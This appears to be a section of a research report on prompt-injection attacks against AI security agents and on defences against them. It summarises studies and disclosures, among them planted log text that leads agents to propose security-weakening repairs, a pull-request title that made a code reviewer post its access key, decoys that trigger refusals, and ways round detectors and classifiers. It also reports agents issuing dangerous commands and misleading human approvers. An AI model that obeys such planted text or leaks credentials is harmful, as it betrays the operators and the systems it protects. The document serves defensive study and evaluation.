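Including ordinary misses, about 74% of the attacks got past Flash-Lite and 29% got past Gemini 4. The stronger model was harder to fool, although it faced fewer attempts. Telling a model to treat every log field as data does little against a cover story. The agent would need to check the story against a source the attacker can't write to, such as the company's record of approved repairs.

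Closing one alert did not always hide the attack. Canale also tested a complete system in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to people. The attacking model targeted seven attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict. It got the alert closed in two cases, but both attacks had also set off another alert. Seven cases is a small sample. In three new simulations, the same system missed four of 23 such attacks without any manipulation.

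These results don't provide a success rate for attacks on the security agents that companies buy. Rates for general assistants can't be used instead, because an agent that books travel, for example, has different tools and evidence. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, describes a test closer to practice. Seymour checked which log fields survive passage through a production logging system and whether text in them can steer the agents built on that system. The poster's abstract lists possible effects, such as suppressed detections and pointless investigations, but gives no rates.

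### Wrong actions

Security agents can take wrong actions even when nobody is misleading them. When Canale's system acted automatically on the model's verdicts, about two of its 16 actions each day targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. It contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes, while people who reviewed every alert contained 32, after a median of 28.7 minutes.

Pasquini and colleagues tried to make a security agent take wrong actions. They had no account on the target system and no knowledge of its agent. They sent requests that caused errors, which let them insert a false explanation into the logs, along with a plausible repair that would weaken security. The repair might be to downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or to add a software source that the attacker controls.

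The team attacked two kinds of agent on three demonstration services, using GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). Over 180 trials, the agents adopted the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. The attack worked least often on a hotel-booking service, at 82%, because the attackers could write only to records of web addresses, which garbled their text.

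Ten ready-made prompt injections all failed in the same setting, although the researchers tried each one three times on the service, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognized the text as malicious in more than half of these trials. It had far less reason to suspect a false explanation, because its task was to find an explanation.

Agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the server program, which the attacker had never mentioned, and added it to its report. A person asked to approve the repair would have seen accurate internal details and might have trusted the rest of the report.

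In this study, an attack succeeded if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another model compared the agent's proposal with the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 comparisons they checked by hand.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems. He planted 32 texts in logs, error reports and similar records, ran each five times, and intercepted the models' commands so that none took effect. He also ran ten harmless records as a control. In the table, a dangerous command is one that could, for example, change permissions or read passwords.

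| Model | Planted command issued | Any dangerous command issued | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

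Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials, so the planted text probably changed its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands no more often under attack than on harmless records, so most of those commands may reflect its usual way of working. Shah identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, which makes the last two columns less certain than the first.

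Models that recognized an attack did not always respond safely. Sonnet noticed the planted text in 115 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data away, but still issued the rest. The remaining command would have changed a system setting if Shah had not intercepted it.

Adding an instruction to report findings without carrying out fixes reduced the share of planted commands that agents ran to 30% for Llama and to under 2% for every other model. An operator who adds it gives up automatic repair. The instruction also doesn't protect against a false diagnosis that persuades a person to make the harmful change.

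Prompt-injection detectors hardly helped. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detected one of Shah's 32 texts and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both recognized the same texts when they were not formatted as logs. Pasquini and colleagues' false explanations also consistently evaded Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. These detectors mainly look for commands, but a log note on how to repair a fault looks like ordinary technical writing.

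Pasquini and colleagues propose removing user-written text from the logs before the agent receives them. In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at finding faults. This defense is harder to apply to an agent that investigates intrusions, because the agent often needs the attacker's text, such as a malicious web request, as evidence.

### Flaws in code-review and triage agents

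A build pipeline automatically tests and packages software when someone changes the code. It often holds passwords and access keys, such as those needed to publish the finished program. An AI reviewer running inside the pipeline may be able to read these credentials, and it also processes text from strangers.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a prompt injection flaw that he called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan confirm it. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, an instruction in the title of a pull request made Claude Code Security Review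 post its own access key as a public comment.

In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster republished, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100. The company told him that the tool was not designed to withstand prompt injection, the same warning it gives users. It then expanded its security advice and blocked a command that lists running programs. Blocking the command removes one way to get the key, but the model can still follow instructions from a stranger's pull request.

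The risk also depends on how a project configures its pipeline. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. If a project overrides this default so that the reviewer can work on outsiders' code, it gives them a way to reach those secrets.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization, disclosed a related flaw in July 2026. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted text across the source code of a software library. When a user asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to check the library for security problems, the text could lead the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's computer. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5.

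Users were exposed only if they had turned on a mode in which the agent approves its own commands. In this mode, a classifier runs commands it labels safe and sends only risky ones to the user for approval (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack therefore had to get past both the agent and the classifier. Milanov and Khlaaf's demonstration shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

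The AI Now Institute argues that developers cannot fix the flaw within the model, because language models can't reliably separate data from instructions. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted material if the agent can run code, has access to sensitive systems or informs security decisions. It also doubts that human approval would help, since people who receive many requests stop examining them. There is a strong case against letting an agent that reads untrusted material run commands on a computer that holds real passwords. But the demonstration offers little support for ruling out every such agent that informs security decisions, which would exclude almost every security tool that uses a language model, including one that can only add a note to an alert.

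Agents that summarize logs have had similar problems. In September 2025, a researcher at the security company LevelBlue showed that text planted in log files could influence AI agents in three services. LevelBlue later named Microsoft as the vendor in the third case, which involved Windows event logs. Microsoft had decided that the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate repair.

All of these flaws became known through researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real victims. Criminals have used agents in other ways. Shah mentions an attack on Amazon's Q Developer, a programming assistant, in which someone modified the product itself by adding an instruction to delete cloud resources. Guan, by contrast, only had to open a pull request.

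### How agents are scored

Testers can score a tool that only labels files by its verdicts. For an agent, they need to record at least whether the attacker achieved their goal, whether the agent still completed its real task, and whether its final verdict was right. An agent can reach the right verdict without completing its task, for example by correctly labeling an alert malicious but not finding out which accounts the attacker used.

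Suppose testers give an agent 100 genuine attacks, each with planted text that asks it to reveal a password.

| Password revealed? | Verdict | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Malicious | 12 |
| Yes | Benign | 8 |
| No | Benign | 10 |
| No | None | 5 |
| No | Malicious | 65 |

The attacker obtained the password in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent gave a wrong verdict in 18. At least one of these failures occurred in 35 runs, so a vendor could truthfully report either figure alone and still understate how often the agent failed. The agent may also have left some investigations unfinished in the other 65 runs.

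Counting closed alerts can make a system look much less safe than counting lost attacks. In Canale's complete system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks. But in the three original simulations, it lost none of the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on it, because each attack had another alert.

Few benchmarks combine realistic security work with a deliberate attack on the agent. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, introduces ALERT-BENCH, in which an agent receives one alert, searches a working log system and decides whether to pass the alert to a person. This closely resembles the first stage of an analyst's job. The evidence comes from recordings of earlier attacks, and the attackers were probably not writing for a language model. In an older benchmark, ExCyTIn-Bench, agents also search security logs,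 but they answer questions about an incident instead of deciding how to handle an alert.

Benchmarks with planted text tend not to resemble security work closely. AgentDojo records whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes its real task, but the tasks are everyday ones. The adaptive benchmark from Jain and colleagues includes only a few tasks like those a security tool performs. Shah's LogJack uses realistic cloud records and measures dangerous commands, but not whether the agent found the real fault. The collection from Karanjai and colleagues is closer to security work, since its text is planted in security logs and one of the attacker's goals is to hide an intrusion.

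Testers also can't replace the model with a simulation. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time when labels had no protection, but the real model never obeyed them.

### Planted text as a defence

Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers, who now also run AI agents. The security company Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alert when someone reads them, but an alert leaves little time to respond to an automated attack. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of its research, notes that in an earlier test the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, about eight minutes after the decoys had revealed them.

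Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop the agent as well. The researchers hid a short text on a forbidden subject in one fake password. When an attacking agent reads it, the model or its provider may refuse to continue. GuardBreaker seems to have been meant to stop AI malware scanners in a similar way.

Tracebit tested five models in a practice cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. Each agent started with limited access and instructions to do as much as it could without destroying anything. The table gives averages over the five models from 152 runs.

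| Result of the attack | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed at least one route | 91% | 15% |
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent also secured lasting access | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. The decoy had less effect on Kimi K2.6, which completed a route in 80% of runs without it and 22% with it. The decoy's subject had to suit the model. Decoys about dangerous biology stopped the American models, while topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best on Chinese models from Chinese providers.

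If the runs were divided evenly, each model had about 15 with the decoy, so Opus's true success rate could be as high as about 20% even though it had no successes. Tracebit compared the planted text with an account that had no decoy. A decoy with ordinary contents would have been a better control, because Tracebit's earlier research found that agents did less damage when warned that they might face deception. Still, the fall from 91% to 15% is large, and the most likely cause is that the text triggered refusals.

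Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that the method works only on models with safety rules, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit has not tested models without safety rules, or OpenAI's models. It has published its texts, so attackers can build filters that remove them. Finding texts that work takes some effort, because most texts that cause a refusal on their own failed once the agent's context held tens of thousands of tokens of other material.

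The defender's own agents can also run into the planted text. An agent that checks every stored password for signs of a break-in might refuse to continue just when the defender needs it. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models from companies the defender doesn't use, but this fails if the attacker and the defender use the same model.

Other defenders might try to take over the attacking agent instead of stopping it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that replies from a malicious web server could hijack a penetration-testing agent, potentially giving the server's owner access to the tester's computer. They demonstrated this on their own framework and then added several layers of protection. Such a trap can also harm a tester whom the defender has hired.

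## Defences and how well they hold under attack

Defences that keep the attacker's text away from the model have generally worked better than defences that warn the model about it. In the most direct comparison, misleading code comments still worked in 42–99% of cases when the prompt warned against them, while a filter that deleted suspect comments let less than 3% through. But the attacker hadn't designed any of those comments to get past the filter, and many tools can't delete the text they have to judge. Limiting what an agent may do can stop an attacker from misusing it, but the attacker may still be able to make it reach the wrong verdict.

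### Four defences against the same attack

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four vulnerability detectors against misleading comments, which defeated them in 91–100% of cases. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and compares code with past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several GPT-4o agents argue about the code. The researchers then added four defences, one at a time. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row, which gives the share of saved comments that got past the filter.

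| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate code-only analysis | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Comment filter | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

One defence was a warning to the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and rely on the code alone. Detectors often cited this rule and then broke it. OpenVul and VulTrial later repeated a comment's claim as fact in their own reasoning. VulnLLM-R spent extra effort considering whether the comment was justified, then accepted it. Asking the detector to judge the code first was only slightly more effective, because the same model still had the comments in its prompt.

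For the separate analysis, the researchers ran the detector on the code without comments and supplied the result to the final review. This protected VulnLLM-R completely. It hardly protected VulTrial, because VulTrial's agents are supposed to challenge earlier conclusions and they rejected this one. Vul-RAG looked up more past vulnerabilities after the code-only analysis, and the new material could override the earlier result. A code-only analysis therefore helps only if later stages can't discard its result. A developer could, for example, have a person review the code whenever the final verdict is more lenient than the code-only one.

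The filter is a second language model that deletes any comment it judges can't be checked against the visible code. Its results are not directly comparable with those of the other defences, because it faced only saved comments from earlier attacks, while the attacker could revise comments for up to five rounds against the others. With the separate analysis in place, saved comments worked on OpenVul 18.3% of the time, and revision raised this to 49.6%. The filter also has to process the attacker's text, so it may have the same weakness as the detectors it protects, but the experiment did not test it against an adaptive attack.

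### Removing text before the model receives it

Such a filter also deletes honest comments, such as a developer's note that another part of the program has already checked a length. Such a note can be true and useful even if the visible code can't confirm it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected the simpler option of deleting all comments because earlier research had found that comments help models detect flaws. But their comparison of defences measured only attack success, so it doesn't show how the filter would affect reviews of honest code.

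Thornton tested deleting all comments from code that contained a fixed set of misleading ones. Deletion raised Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%, but lowered DeepSeek's from 93% to 89%. Thornton concludes that deletion hurts weaker models by removing helpful context. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek also scored 89% on code that had never contained comments, and the four-point difference could easily be chance.

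Pull-request descriptions are easier to do without. Alexopoulos and colleagues reversed 28 approvals by removing text, and hiding the description alone was enough for 16 of them. It was enough for 12 of the 16 reversals with Claude Code but only 4 of the 12 with CodeRabbit, which suggests that commit messages and code comments influenced CodeRabbit more.

Hiding the entire description from the AI reviewer is a stronger defence than filtering it, because no model has to decide which sentences are safe. The attacker gains nothing by improving the description and has to change the code instead, as in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. The AI reviewer loses the contributor's explanation of what the change is for, but a human reviewer can still read it.

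Removing too much from a tool's input can make the tool less useful. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines text that imitates trusted records, so that a model mistakes an attacker's text for genuine data, such as the sender of an email. Stripping the characters that allow such imitation reduced attack success on structured data from 31–43% to at most 3%, depending on the model. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the same characters appear in web addresses and file paths, which security tools need.

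*PARSE* (2026) notes that paraphrasing rewrites legitimate statements of authority along with planted ones. In an investigation, the exact wording may also be evidence, which paraphrasing would change.

Some tools can't remove the text they analyse, because the harm may lie entirely in the words. A phishing filter has to process the message, and a scanner for agent skills has to process the instructions.

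### Marking untrusted text

When the text has to stay, a developer can mark it so the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which represents data with a limited set of characters. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the prompt and instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

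The team tested spotlighting on 2023 models with 1,000 documents, each containing a simple instruction to reply with a particular keyword. Delimiters cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 60% to roughly half that. When the model summarized documents, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

Each method has a drawback for security tools. An attacker who learns which delimiters a tool uses can imitate them. Hines and colleagues warn that datamarking may not suit code, where spacing and symbols can carry meaning. Encoding avoids that problem, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made so many mistakes with encoded text that the team recommended it only for the most capable models.

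Part of the benefit of marking may come from a side effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to inserted marks breaking up the tokens of a planted command, which makes the model less likely to react to the command. If so, marking should work less well against a false statement, whose effect doesn't depend on a familiar command.

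*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marking alone doesn't guarantee security. Suppose a function f turns each text x into a marked text f(x), and no two texts have the same marked version. Then f(x) preserves all the information in x, including any commands. So for any model that follows commands in x, there is another possible model that follows the same commands in f(x). Security therefore depends on whether the model in use ignores commands in marked text, which the surrounding software can't check in advance.

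Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. Under the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, the benefit of spotlighting varied widely between models. *AgentShield* (2026) concludes that delimiters can't be an agent's only defence and notes that they produce no alert during an attack, so a security team would have no sign that an attacker was trying different versions of an attack.

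Most tests of marking used obvious commands as the planted text. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations left out planted text written like ordinary professional content. Marks can show a model where a statement came from but not whether it is true.

Warnings in the prompt also look better in fixed tests than when the attacker can revise the attack. Thornton's main set of misleading comments caused 14 misses with an ordinary prompt and 4 with a prompt that called all comments untrusted. A more elaborate prompt that prescribed a method of analysis left 10. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker revise the comments, and a similar warning did little for three of their four detectors, though they also used different models and harder code.

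A developer can mark trusted data. In the experiment on imitated records, the researchers added a random tag to each genuine field name and told the models to trust only fields with the right tag. Attack success on structured data fell to at most 3%. Accuracy hardly changed for the OpenAI and Google models, but fell by five to seven percentage points for the two Claude models. A similar method might help against malware such as macOS.Gaslight, which imitates the markers of an analysis program. Tagging can't expose a lie in a field that outsiders are supposed to fill in, such as a code comment.

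### Training the model

Training a model to rank an operator's instructions above other text works well against planted commands, but a model that resists them can still be vulnerable to false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defences followed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions, while 49.1% of 108 attacks that used false data succeeded on the same agent. The tasks came from AgentDojo, so the rates don't transfer directly to security work.

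*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which examines attacks on AI-assisted digital investigations, attributes this gap to the assumption in current defences that an attack will arrive as an instruction. For example, the detector DataSentinel gives a model an instruction and raises an alarm if the inspected text stops the model from following it. A false statement in a seized document doesn't stop the model from following the instruction, so DataSentinel raises no alarm.

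A model can also be trained to reason from evidence, as VulnLLM-R was. It was the most resistant of the four detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested without defences, but misleading comments still defeated it 91.2% of the time. Training cannot enable a model to confirm a claim about code it has never received. For that, the model needs access to the missing evidence, such as the rest of the project or, in the phishing defence InjectDefuser, the brand's genuine web address.

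Most buyers also can't train the model inside a commercial product, so they depend on the vendor for this defence.

### Restricting what untrusted data can do

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and uses fixed rules to decide what it may affect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft design named FIDES.

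Suppose an agent is investigating a laptop and can search logs, disconnect the machine and email a report. FIDES gives each piece of data a label that records whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label, so a single untrusted log entry makes the whole context untrusted. Before the agent disconnects the laptop or sends an email, ordinary software compares the label with a policy. If the policy forbids that action in an untrusted context, the software blocks it, even if the log entry caused the model to request it.

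If FIDES used only labels, the agent could do almost nothing after its first log search. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the main model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. To get a fact from a variable, the main model queries a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a related design. The main model writes a program for the task before it sees any untrusted data, and a quarantined model extracts values from that data while the program runs. Untrusted text can change those values but can't add steps to the program.

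In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when Costa and colleagues enforced suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked on every design they tried, including FIDES. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL. On a recent model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL's policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer legitimate tasks. The paper's design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security without that drop in completed tasks.

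The most informative 2026 test for evasion used false data instead of commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* ran 108 of these attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent with each defence, and the table gives the share that succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted commands | 50.0% |
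| AlignmentCheck | A model checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before handling untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random field tags | Labels genuine data unpredictably | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates planning from untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks and restricts data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits the agent's tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

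Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Progent and the random tags kept this share above 80%. CaMeL's normal version did little better than the version without policies because a programming error removed labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Fixed rules can provide a guarantee only if the software that enforces them is correct.

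These designs also take work to set up. CaMeL writes its program before it receives a tool's output, so someone must describe the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of CaMeL with several agents, found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance, but describes writing them as a modest one-time task. Writing good policies for many tools is harder, and a mistake can block useful work or let an attack through.

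Defences vary widely in speed and running cost. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and warnings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports spending $5.40 on CaMeL and $76.07 on FIDES to run 17 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, or about 32 cents and $4.47 per task. These amounts exclude the main vision model, which ran on the researchers' own hardware. The difference would be significant for a team handling thousands of alerts a day.

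### Why isolation leaves the verdict exposed

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions and one final answer would be right whatever the data contained. Forwarding a log to a manager fits this definition when the agent doesn't have to interpret the log. Deciding whether a file is malicious doesn't, because the right answer depends on the file. The attacker's data must therefore influence the verdict of any useful tool.

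A quarantined model that can answer only "malicious" or "benign" can't reveal a password or run a command, but an attacker can still evade detection by getting it to choose the wrong word. Information-flow control therefore gives strong protection against misuse of an agent's access but much weaker protection against missed threats. If software automatically closes an alert after a "benign" answer, the attacker can influence that action too, unless a policy requires independent evidence.

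*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that most can't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it finds in untrusted material. It also finds that 33 require extra computation. Much security work involves such tasks. For example, an investigator may use a suspicious log entry to decide where to look next.

Least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access its job requires, is a simpler way to limit the damage. An AI code reviewer that can't read publishing keys can't post them in a comment, however well an attacker words a pull request. This protection doesn't depend on the model and takes little effort to set up. Progent applies the same principle to individual tool calls, for example by restricting whom an agent may email. The 22.2% of attacks that got past it show how hard it is to write limits that block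 every harmful action but still allow useful ones.

Restricting an agent's access also limits what it can do for the defender. An agent that can't disconnect a laptop from the network has to wait for a person to do it while the intruder keeps working. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent take steps that are easy to reverse and require approval for actions such as installing software or changing permissions.

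### Checks after the model answers

An output filter is software that checks a model's answer before it leaves the system. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The strongest of those failed after 247 to 277 rounds of attack, so a 200-round test would have made them look secure. An output filter can work this well when the operator knows what to look for, such as a particular password, but it can't pick out a wrong "benign" verdict this way because it looks the same as a correct one.

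A person can check the answer instead, but this helps only if they have independent evidence. In demonstrations for *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, coding agents asked users to approve a merge and justified it with reasoning based on false data. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer who trusted the other 13 explanations would have looked in the wrong place. The approval screen should therefore show the original file or log entry next to the agent's summary.

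A product can keep the number of requests manageable by requiring human review only when an action has serious consequences or the product's checks disagree.

Text aimed at an AI system can itself be a sign that a file is malicious, and a search for such text can raise an alert even if the model returns a "benign" verdict. Fetterman argues that defenders should keep AI in the analysis pipeline but build it to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction.

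The comments that Wu and Nita-Rotaru used resembled ordinary developer notes, so a search for comments addressed to an AI would probably miss many of them. Thornton tried a broader search with about 30 patterns and warned the model about any suspicious comments the search found. This defence recovered none of the missed flaws, mainly because those flaws were hard to find even without misleading comments.

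### Whether the layers fail together

ESET recommends that security teams check an AI verdict with several layers and several models. Layering is meant to force an input to get past every check. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes this argument for combining detectors that work in different ways. It notes that adaptive attacks had already beaten eight published defences against planted instructions before Nasr and colleagues beat 12.

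Layers multiply protection only if they fail on different inputs. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At zero correlation, two layers that each miss 10% together miss 1%. If they always miss the same inputs, they together miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for tools that check an agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before they run. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search for patterns in the text. The others were GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude model, including Sonnet 5. The table shows two typical pairs.

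| Pair | Missed separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models both missed the same dangerous action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation between the rules' misses and the language model's was close to zero. Yang also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers, which was about 1.3 for the two language models and about 2.1 for the rules with one model.

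Using models from different companies helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, pairing it with any of the other models was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured, arises because some cases are hard for every model, so it is unclear how much comes from shared weaknesses in the models.

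Fixed rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cloud and software-building cases they hadn't been designed for. A layer can fail independently of the others and still catch too little to be useful. Yang's statistical tests also found no clear connection between the rules and the models, but couldn't establish that they were independent.

How testers count undecided cases changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. If those count as caught, it missed 1.4% of the actions, the best result of any layer. If nobody reviews them and the actions go ahead, it missed 9.8%, an ordinary result. As with refusals, sending a case for review protects the user only if the product fails closed and someone examines the case.

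Yang did not test the two layers against an adaptive attacker, who could look for actions that get past both. Yang warns that an operator can't treat two apparently independent layers as protection against such an attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attacks on seven jailbreak safeguards protecting Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, both from 2023. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. The same requests tended to get past different safeguards. But two separate runs of one attack on a model with no safeguards agreed just as closely, with a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The experiment couldn't show that any two safeguards failed independently.

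It also showed that results for individual safeguards can mislead buyers. One safeguard, a language model trained to classify harmful text, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while most of the others made little difference. A different attack, using a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 19% of the time against that same safeguard. When the researchers tested all the safeguards together, more attacks got through than expected from the separate results, in every comparison precise enough to tell.

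These results favour combining tools that rely on different evidence over adding more language models. A misleading comment can't change the findings of a conventional analyser that ignores comments, and sandbox inspection of a skill is based on what the skill does. Thornton found that giving models the findings of conventional analysis raised detection from about 92.5% to 96.9% without a second model run. Checking the code both with and without comments reached 96.1% but cost twice as much. The 96.9% figure probably overstates the benefit of conventional analysis, since Thornton had confirmed that such tools could find every flaw in the test.

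Each extra layer can also add false alarms. If two independent layers each flag 5% of harmless files and either can block a file, together they block almost 10%. Measured rates can be higher than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately and expected the combination to reject 60% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but the assembled system rejected 83%.
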